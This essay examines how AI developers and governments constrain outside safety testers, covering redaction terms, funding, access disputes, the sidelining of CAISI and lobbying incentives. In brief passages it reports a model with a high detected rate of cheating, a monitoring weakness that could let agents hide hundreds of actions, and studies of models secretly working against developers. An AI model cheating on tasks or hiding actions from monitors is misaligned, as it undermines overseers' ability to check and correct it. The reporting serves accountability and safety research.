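In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the contract talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

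Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of anything. It redacted confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw an existing contract under which an evaluator may not publish confidential information without the company's consent.

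The developers said they worried that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. Proposed safeguards included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If that ban covered whole organisations and not just individuals, testing organisations would lose the protection they get from having several developers to test.

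By then, evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The last demand suggests that the signatories thought retaliation likely enough to seek protection from it, though such a letter does not show that any had happened.

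Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

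OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research has a similar rule. According to Apollo's summary, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them.

| Work | What the developer could hold back | What the tester could tell readers about it |
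|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, June) | Any conclusion that relied on non-public information | That OpenAI had this right and had reviewed the post |
| METR and Redwood's test of agent monitoring (OpenAI, July and August) | Sensitive information | Nothing about particular redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
| METR and Redwood's Hugging Face investigation (OpenAI, August) | Any non-public information beyond the outline of scope and terms | Whether important information was missing |
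| METR's embedded team (Anthropic, October) | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Whether it thought each redaction justified |
| Apollo's embedded team (OpenAI, November) | Confidential information, but no finding merely for being unfavourable | How redactions affected its conclusions |

The later terms are better for readers than the earlier ones because they let testers describe redactions. This gives developers more reason to avoid redacting, since the public learns that something is missing. However, it does not address criticisms that testers never wrote down.

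Such terms can also keep much of the evidence from being published. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined whether Anthropic's progress was speeding up, under an arrangement separate from the embedded team. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. The finding was awkward for a company that was preparing to go public and whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. METR published it on 5 November without most of the evidence it considered most useful, because Anthropic had used its right to redact non-public information.

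Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR.

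The second reason is serious, and it would apply equally to a tester with legal powers. But besides removing supporting evidence, the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Readers have to take METR's word that its evidence supports the published range.

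One partial remedy is to let someone else read the full text. In March 2026, METR read the unredacted version of a risk report that Anthropic had written about its own model, Claude Opus 4.6, and publicly assessed the scope of Anthropic's redactions and the reasons given for them (METR, 2026). If METR had written the report, someone else would need to review the redactions, preferably someone who does not depend on Anthropic for future invitations.

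### Who chooses and pays the tester

In September Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners and had announced an agreement to form a joint business group in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The evaluators' letter argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

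Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no settled standards for funding, and it has discussed pilots with non-profits that would fund their own work. Nothing suggests that Faculty has softened a finding. But Accenture could lose the evaluation contract over a critical report and, if relations worsened, some of its other business with Anthropic. It therefore has more to lose than a tester that only wants to be given access again.

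METR, by contrast, is funded by donations, and in August it announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. The $400,000 in credits it used at OpenAI is less than one per cent of that, so it could presumably have paid for them. But OpenAI also gave more important help, of a kind that even a tester that pays all its own bills needs from the developer. During the investigation, the company raised the limit on how much text its models would process for the team from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of a word). It also switched off safety filters that had been blocking the team's analysis, a step the investigators call crucial.

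Anthropic has sorted its evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the bottom tier. It reviews a single chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Caution with a newcomer that handles dangerous secrets is reasonable, but SecureBio is writing its review knowing that Anthropic will then decide whether to move it up. A newcomer that writes a severe review can suffer for it by being kept in the bottom tier, even if it keeps its existing access. Similarly, the stock analysts who lost speaking time after a downgrade were the ones without prestige.

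OpenAI chose four assessors for its first round in November. Apollo and METR had long records as testers. Transluce is a research group that also evaluates models, and Goodfire is a company that studies models' internal workings. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Mowshowitz criticises the terms at length but calls the four good picks, so it would be hard to argue that OpenAI shopped for friendly reviewers.

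Goodfire's role is the least like testing. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work, and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The work may well make models safer, but it gives the public little independent check on OpenAI.

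### Which questions, and which staff

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. The November agreements provide less than that. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different stages of training. Their access depends on what OpenAI thinks each evaluation needs.

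METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, and sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour. Transluce has about six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and will not be able to publish results about internal-only models. Apollo has six people for four months and will publish two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. According to Mowshowitz, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments.

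No law required OpenAI to do any of this, and a first attempt with four outside teams would be hard to run without limits. OpenAI has also talked of a longer second assessment by Transluce in early 2027, with broader access. But a tester that answers only the questions it has agreed on can report candidly, without toning anything down, and still leave the public with a flattering picture. The problem is who controls the scope, and in November OpenAI kept most of that control.

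OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview. Apollo can publish anything based on these interviews only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of unverified rumors, but it also lets the company keep an engineer's warning out of the report if no document supports it. METR had asked developers in October to allow private interviews.

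Earlier in the autumn OpenAI had dismissed three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had broken company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about the company searching their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed that characterisation and said that close collaboration with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

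Both accounts could be true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something useful. Mowshowitz writes that all three had been closely involved with the Hugging Face report. That makes the dismissals look worse but does not establish a motive, and without seeing the messages, an outsider cannot judge whether OpenAI applied its rules fairly.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend on the motive. An engineer who has watched three colleagues leave will hesitate to mention something an evaluator didn't ask about. Opponents of compulsion predict that a legal duty would make employees stop volunteering such information, but the OpenAI case suggests that they can stop under a voluntary deal as well.

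### Harsh findings and what followed them

Despite these restrictions, METR has repeatedly published criticism of the companies that gave it access. In May METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It thought a staff survey provided little evidence either way, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

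In the June evaluation, METR wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR and Redwood then spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

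Access continued after each of these reports. In August, three months after METR's critical review, Anthropic opened its internal data for the study of its speed, and in October it gave desks to the six METR staff. OpenAI gave METR access to test its monitoring less than a month after the June evaluation, and it signed the November agreement after both the Hugging Face report and the monitoring report had appeared. METR's publication list includes further reviews of Anthropic's work in October and November. Reuters' account of the October talks is critical of both developers but names no tester that either had expelled over a report.

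Government testers, which have less to fear from developers, have also published unwelcome material. When discussing agents from companies other than OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues cite an AISI incident report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing.

This record is evidence against the simplest version of the dependence argument, in which a developer ends a tester's access for criticising it. It is weaker evidence against the argument as a whole, because each of METR's criticisms came with some reassurance. In May METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, based on other evidence. In June it said that because the model had misbehaved openly, OpenAI would probably also catch something worse. In August the investigators thanked OpenAI for its help and praised the precedent. These may all have been honest judgments. But none of the reports called for a developer to stop a release,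 so nobody knows how a developer would treat a tester that did.

The tester in these cases was also METR, which is the hardest tester to drop without attracting attention. Much of the new access came when both developers were under heavy political pressure to show that someone was monitoring them, and OpenAI linked its November agreements to the AI safety accord it had signed at the White House in September. A small tester might have a different experience in a year with less political pressure.

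Developers also controlled what happened after testers reported problems. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. A developer has little reason to punish a tester for a critical report if it can accept the report, announce its own fixes and still release its models on schedule.

Access can also lapse without a dispute. METR's *Featured Research* page, which lists its evaluations, shows no partnership with a developer between March 2023, when METR's predecessor had tested GPT-4 and Claude, and August 2024. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a blog post from that period, includes Claude 2 among the early tests and reports no sign of special access since. METR said, in a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that companies had given it some non-public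 access and computing credits, but that it had no formal arrangements or commitments.

Nobody seems to have punished METR in those seventeen months. The developers had promised it nothing. However, an outsider could not distinguish such a gap from one caused by a developer taking offence. During the same period, METR could have freely tested only models that developers publish for anyone to run, as it did in 2025 with the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models.

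### Why published reports alone cannot reveal softening

Reading more reports would not show how often testers soften them, because readers cannot see what a tester would have written if its access were secure. Suppose a tester privately considers a weakness grave but publishes it as moderate. Readers see criticism and conclude that the tester is fearless. Another tester looks timid for reporting no problems, even though it found none.

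The private versions of these reports are often much fuller than the public ones. OpenAI received 61 pages on the weaknesses in its monitoring, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not decide on their own to disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the summary, and they said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent. The difference in length proves little, because a responsible tester would not publish instructions for evading a security system. Someone would have to read both versions to tell how much of the omitted material was dangerous to publish and how much was only embarrassing.

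Some findings never reach a draft, so the published reports are a selection made partly by the companies they describe. A company may have left METR's spring exercise without public notice, and nobody investigated the questions that OpenAI kept out of scope in July. CAISI's halted assessments are also missing, for a reason unrelated to developers.

The direct evidence of pressure is also biased, because nearly all of it comes from METR, which writes footnotes about its motives. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to maximise transparency by default and let readers judge the quality and limits of an evaluation. A tester that ignores this advice will look more independent than METR simply because it has admitted nothing, so METR's disclosures are a poor reason to suspect it more than other testers.

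Better evidence of testers' independence would require a record of every change to a draft report, including who requested it, and an outside reader allowed to see all of it. That reader could find criticisms that were removed after the developer commented, but not those that the tester chose not to write down. Detecting those would require a second tester with guaranteed access to examine the same model independently. Even then, a milder report from the first tester might only mean that it had less time or skill.

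## When a government controls the tester's access and reports

Only a government can guarantee a tester's access by law, and it would probably choose one of its own bodies, such as AISI or CAISI, as the tester. The body's staff would no longer need a developer's permission, but they would still need ministers to fund them, choose their head and let them publish. Events in 2026 showed how much officials could already do to both bodies, even though neither body had legal powers over developers.

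### How AISI lost and regained access to new models

On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had at first held back a full public release of Mythos because of the model's skill at finding software flaws.

In September Anthropic did not give AISI the next version, Mythos 5.1. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* recounts that the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in the Commons after the Financial Times reported that the company had withheld its latest model. AISI confirmed in a published letter that it had not received the model. Anthropic had told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had it, according to the extract in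 The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

The cause is less certain. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that Politico relied on two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that an unnamed British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment.

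The closest thing to confirmation from a developer is in Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1. The company said it was coordinating with the American government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's story. Officials therefore probably had a say in who received the model, but the statement doesn't show that they asked Anthropic to exclude AISI.

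The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". Yet Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* notes that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. Both statements can be true if the Americans only insisted on going first. But if a tester has to finish its work before a launch, going last may be as bad as getting no access.

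According to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said ministers had spent weeks talking to the American government and the developers "to retain access".

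"Retain" is an odd word for access that was lost and recovered, but The Indian Express points out that ministers had never confirmed losing access to any model except Mythos 5.1. Narayan named only one of the models under test. It came from Google, while Politico's story was about OpenAI and Anthropic, so the announcement doesn't establish whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and the interruption to Mythos 5.1 had begun earlier, so the figure probably reflects when the news was published more than how long access was interrupted. Asked about access to frontier models, Narayan said that anyone relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

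None of these accounts suggests that AISI lost access because of something it had written. A ban that applies whatever the tester publishes does not increase p, the extra risk that comes with a harsh report, and a milder report on Mythos would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1. The episode could still make AISI more cautious, because if the White House can decide when AISI sees a model, both AISI and the British government that negotiates for it have a reason to avoid embarrassing the White House.

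### What officials did to CAISI

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, then gave the job to Chris Fall, who had served at the Department of Energy in Trump's first term. Unnamed sources told the Daily Signal that the department settled on Fall while Burns was still being onboarded (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). A department official thanked Burns and said only that it had decided to go another way. Transformer reported that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly out of antipathy to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns had to leave once the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic.

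The accounts agree that officials chose Burns and quickly replaced him, but they cite no named source for the motive. If the reported motive is right, officials objected to one particular company more than to industry ties in general. They could reasonably have worried about a tester led by someone who had just left a developer, but Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, stayed on as CAISI's head of AI safety.

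In May the department removed the part of its website that described CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which had been announced weeks earlier. Transformer says the department gave no explanation. Nothing suggests that the agreements had ended, and two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that testing continued.

According to the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI in June to pause its public reports while the administration implemented Trump's new executive order on AI security. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays this along with a White House spokeswoman's reply that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which neither confirms nor denies the instruction. The halt in publication is easier to establish.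 In November the Associated Press, in a story carried by La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun in August to ask why.

Fall had also left by then. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that he resigned in July and that a Commerce spokesperson said Arvind Raman, the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would act as CAISI's head. In November the centre still had no permanent leader, and it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

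Critics of that arrangement fear the White House could suppress findings to please the industry. Others think working closer to the president might bring the centre money and attention. Both could happen, since an adviser close to the president may have more influence over decisions but less freedom to tell the public what it found.

There is little sign that developers wanted CAISI silenced. A week before the Journal's story, OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI. Senator Ted Budd, a member of the president's party, argued in June that more of the centre's research would help American companies compete (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). A company can easily support a tester in public, and outsiders don't know what its lobbyists say in private. But on the available evidence, the pause looks more like political control than capture by firms.

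### How voluntary the American deals are

While CAISI fell silent, other parts of the government decided which models companies could release. In June, a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A member of the House of Lords said that Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes. The block covered all foreign nationals, according to Business Standard, and Anthropic had to negotiate for weeks to get it lifted.

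CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Transformer nevertheless concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence. It says the outcome depended on a contest among the president's advisers, several cabinet members and business leaders. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a similar rivalry, including a clash between Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. A legal right of access would have made no difference to CAISI here, because it already had the model but had no standing in the decision.

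Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners, according to a source cited in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. In a memo that supports this account, Sam Altman wrote to OpenAI's staff that the company had told the government the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". Transformer says that CAISI again had only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved the release.

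In July, unnamed sources told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the lists of organisations allowed to use their most capable models. A White House official responded that the government did not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies took part voluntarily. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* supports the sources' account, based on what had happened in June.

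The official testing rules don't settle the matter, because the administration kept them private. Trump's June order called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before wider release, reportedly down from 90 in an earlier draft. The order also made the process for measuring cyber abilities classified. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that officials presented the finished framework to selected companies in August, and that three sources told Axios the White House had no plans to publish it. It was also unclear whether any foreign government would count as a "trusted partner" entitled to early access, which became a pressing question for Britain the following month.

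OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft and commented on it together, according to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked to remain free to run A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, during development, and the White House agreed. The request may have been sensible, but the AI Now Institute objects in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that only the participating companies know what the framework contains. CAISI's reports had also stopped, so outsiders could not see the test's rules or its results.

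A developer could legally turn down a test under this framework, but it would be refusing officials who could restrict its exports and had shown that they would do so at very short notice. Earlier in the year, the administration had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". No public account describes a threat to punish a company for declining a test, and officials gave security as the reason for the June restrictions. Still, a company's lawyers would have to consider how a refusal might affect its other dealings with the government, so the deal is voluntary in law but less so in practice.

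This gives supporters of compulsion an argument unrelated to softening. A statute can specify which models officials may examine, for how long, and how a company can appeal. Informal pressure has no such limits, and a company that values its relations with the government will hesitate to challenge it. A testing law would leave export controls in place, but would make it harder for officials to present a demand as a favour.

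The White House and the Commerce Department's leadership held this power over developers. It gave CAISI access, but no more freedom to publish what it learned.

### Whom a tester with legal powers would depend on

One objection to compulsory testing is that a law can stop developers from refusing a tester but leave a minister in control of the tester's money, leadership and publications. A minister may sometimes want to bury a finding because it could frighten investors, complicate talks with an ally, or show that the government ignored an earlier warning. A tester inside the minister's department then has a reason to soften the finding, even with full access to the model.

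The AI Security Institute (AISI) is in the same position as CAISI. Its website describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Peter Kyle, as technology secretary, renamed it in a speech in which he also said of the institute, "They are not looking into freedom of speech" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). In June 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, likewise announced CAISI's new name and remit, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

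Ministers can use the same control to get a warning published. On 30 November, Burnham asked AISI to release a letter in which its directors had briefed him on the risks. They had written that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The warning was blunt about companies whose permission AISI needs, but it also suited Burnham, who was about to make control of AI the main theme of Britain's G20 presidency. A finding that embarrassed his government would be a better test of AISI's freedom.

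AISI and CAISI were both working under voluntary deals when ministers renamed them and officials stopped CAISI's reports, so compulsion did not cause any of this. A fair comparison therefore depends on whether a testing law would increase political pressure, and by how much. In the earlier invented example, a right of access with detailed terms reduced pressure from developers from 19 to 4. If pressure from ministers is measured in the same units, a government tester would be under more pressure overall only if the law raised pressure from ministers by more than 15.

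Compulsory testing might well increase political pressure on the tester somewhat. Ministers can ignore an advisory report, but a finding that legally delays a product affects jobs, share prices and relations with the developer's home country. A company that can no longer turn the tester away also has more reason to complain to the tester's minister. If the complaint works, the company influences the report through the government, and an outsider would struggle to tell political control from capture by the company.

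Some political control is legitimate. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the British MPs who want an AI safety law would have AISI supply the technical evidence and ministers decide which risks society should accept, because ministers answer to Parliament. Under this division, elected politicians may decide how to respond to a bad result, and may choose to tolerate it. They have a much weaker claim to decide what the tester found, or to keep it from the legislators who are supposed to hold them to account. Some findings are too dangerous to publish, but officials can use the same excuse to withhold a report that is merely awkward.

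Voters can remove a minister but not the head of an AI company. Davey's question in the Commons and the inquiries from Congress are examples of political accountability, but both followed visible events: a missing model and a sudden end to publications. If a minister had persuaded AISI to drop two paragraphs from a report that still appeared on time, nobody in Parliament would have known to ask about the cut.

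### Why a British law might not have prevented the September loss

Britain's dependence on American developers limits what any British testing law could do, and the September episode shows where the limits lie.

If Parliament had already required every developer to let AISI test a model before releasing it in Britain, the duty would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic made it available only to a set of American organisations. Such a law would cover the models that British people can use, but a model available only in the United States can still help someone attack a British hospital.

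Parliament could instead impose the duty on any company that does business in Britain, wherever it keeps its models. The clause ministers proposed in October for inspecting AI companies might allow something like this, depending on its final wording. But the American government could forbid the company to hand the model over, just as it forbade Anthropic in June to release models to foreign nationals. The company could not obey both governments, and it would presumably obey the American one because its staff, computers and most important regulators are in the United States.

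Britain could respond by fining the company or banning its products, but either would hurt Britain too. In the speech announcing AISI's restored access, Narayan said that frontier AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand vulnerabilities across two government pilots, and he wanted more of this work. A ban might deprive the government of tools it uses to protect itself.

A British legal duty to provide access would have been of some use. According to Politico, the White House only made a request in September, so the companies had to choose between disappointing AISI and annoying the president's staff. Because no law bound them either way, annoying the White House was much more dangerous. If British law had required access, the companies would have had a legal reason to decline, and Washington would have had to drop the matter or issue a formal ban against an ally. Some officials might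 have hesitated to issue a ban, though the June restrictions suggest that others would not have.

Access came back through diplomacy, including talks at a gathering of developers in Scotland and at the United Nations. An American testing law would reach OpenAI and Anthropic far more easily than a British one, but it would guarantee access for CAISI, or whichever agency Congress chose, while AISI would still have to ask for it.

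### What a statute could protect

Supporters of compulsory testing can reply that CAISI was easy to sideline because no law protected it. Transformer argues that writing the centre's role into law, as bills before Congress would do, would help insulate it from political influence. A more detailed law could give the centre's head a fixed term and require reasons for dismissal. It could also set the budget for several years and require the centre to publish its findings by a deadline, with a short list of exceptions for dangerous details.

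In 2026, a duty to publish would have made the June pause unlawful. Instead, the pause only prompted questions from Congress. A rule requiring the tester to publish its agreements would also have made the missing web page unlawful.

Other events would have been harder to prevent. If Burns was still being onboarded, as the Daily Signal's unnamed sources said, he had not yet begun a term that could be protected. An administration that cannot dismiss an unwelcome head can also choose a compliant one from the start. Legislators can fail to provide enough money, and a House rule currently prevents the bill to codify CAISI from authorising more than $20 million. Any duty to publish also needs an exception for secrets. The June order had already classified the measurement of cyber abilities, so officials could have used such an exception to withhold much of CAISI's most important work. Somebody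 outside the ministry, with clearance to read the full report, would have to check that officials were withholding only dangerous information.

None of these protections requires compulsory testing. Congress could give CAISI a fixed-term head and a duty to publish while still letting developers refuse to give it their models. Even if Parliament required every developer to give AISI access, it could leave AISI as a directorate whose minister decides what it publishes.

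## How a legal duty to be tested gives firms reason to lobby over the rules

A statute could protect a tester from developers and from ministers, but legislators have to write it, and officials usually fill in the details. Developers then have a reason to influence both. Opponents of compulsory testing argue that firms could regain control over the rules that they had lost over access. The argument has four premises:

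1. A binding duty to be tested costs developers money.
2. A few firms bear that cost, while the public's benefit is large in total but small for each person.
3. Rule-writers need technical knowledge that the firms mostly hold.
4. Small changes to a rule's thresholds, deadlines and exemptions can remove much of its cost.

If all four hold, developers will lobby over the rules and will often get a weaker test than the public needs.

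### Costs for a few, benefits for everyone

Stigler tried to explain how relatively small groups get the regulation they want. According to ProMarket (2021), part of his answer came from the economist Mancur Olson. Lobbying takes money and organisation, and a few producers can organise more easily than millions of consumers, each of whom has little at stake and can leave the work to others.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer's new model earns $10 million a day more profit than the model it replaces, and a proposed rule would delay its release by 30 days for a review. If the developer never recovers the lost profit, the rule costs it $300 million per launch. Cutting the chance of that rule from 50 to 40 per cent is then worth 0.10 × $300 million, or $30 million per launch. Over four launches it is worth $120 million, and a developer that cared only about profit would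 spend up to that much on lobbying.

Suppose the review would prevent expected harm worth $1.5 billion per launch, shared equally among 300 million people. The rule is then worth $5 per launch to each person, so cutting the rule's chances by ten percentage points costs each person 50 cents per launch, or $2 over four launches. The public loses $600 million in total, five times what the developer gains, but hardly anybody will write to a legislator over $2.

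How much a developer would spend depends heavily on what the law requires:

| Duty (invented costs) | Cost to the developer per launch | Value of a ten-point cut in the chance of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Give a tester access, with no delay | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Hire an auditor, with no delay | $10 million | $1 million |
| Wait 30 days for a review | $300 million | $30 million |

A rule that can hold back a dangerous model therefore attracts far more lobbying than one that only gives a tester access. Developers also have a reason to lobby over which other companies the rule covers, because a developer loses fewer customers if every rival faces the same delay. In that case, the true cost of waiting may be well below $300 million.

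Regulation can help the firms that can best afford it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that a rule may improve safety but weaken competition, because large firms cope better with high fixed costs. His examples include the American bank reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the market. Legislators can exempt small developers from testing, but firms will then lobby over the exemption.

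### What firms know and rule-writers don't

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled a legislature, an agency and a regulated firm in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). The agency sometimes discovers that the firm can do its work cheaply, and the legislature can learn this only from the agency. If the agency keeps quiet, the legislature gives the firm generous terms, and the firm can share the gain with the agency's officials, for instance by offering them jobs later.

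Officials in the model can hide evidence but cannot forge it, so interest groups have the most power when they gain from the legislature's ignorance. The legislature can respond by changing the regulation so that the firm gains less from officials' silence. Applied to AI testing, the model suggests that a developer can benefit if an official simply stays silent. For example, a lobbyist might tell legislators that a thorough test takes three months. If an official who knows it takes three weeks says nothing, the legislators may drop the test.

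Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of research on capture, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), defines capture more broadly, as the process by which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". This definition covers pressure on legislators as well as on agencies, which suits AI because most of the political disputes so far have been over bills. But it would also count it as capture if a company talked officials out of a useless test. Telling capture from good advice still requires Carpenter and Moss's condition that policy move away from the public interest.

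*Law Proofing the Future* also argues that capture is more likely where technology moves fast, industry knows more than its regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to frontier AI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out California's AI law, says the law relies on companies, which have much of the relevant expertise, to design their own risk management. The guide's contributor notes show how small the pool of experts is. After finishing work on the guide, one contributor went to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, and one to the California office that receives developers' incident reports. Nothing suggests that these moves influenced the guide.

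For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 about how the industry influences American policy. They contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and remedies policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in 9.

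A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", where they know more than the people they are negotiating with. This tactic matters especially for a testing law because much of a testing rule is technical detail, such as how long a test lasts, which version of a model it covers and what counts as a failure.

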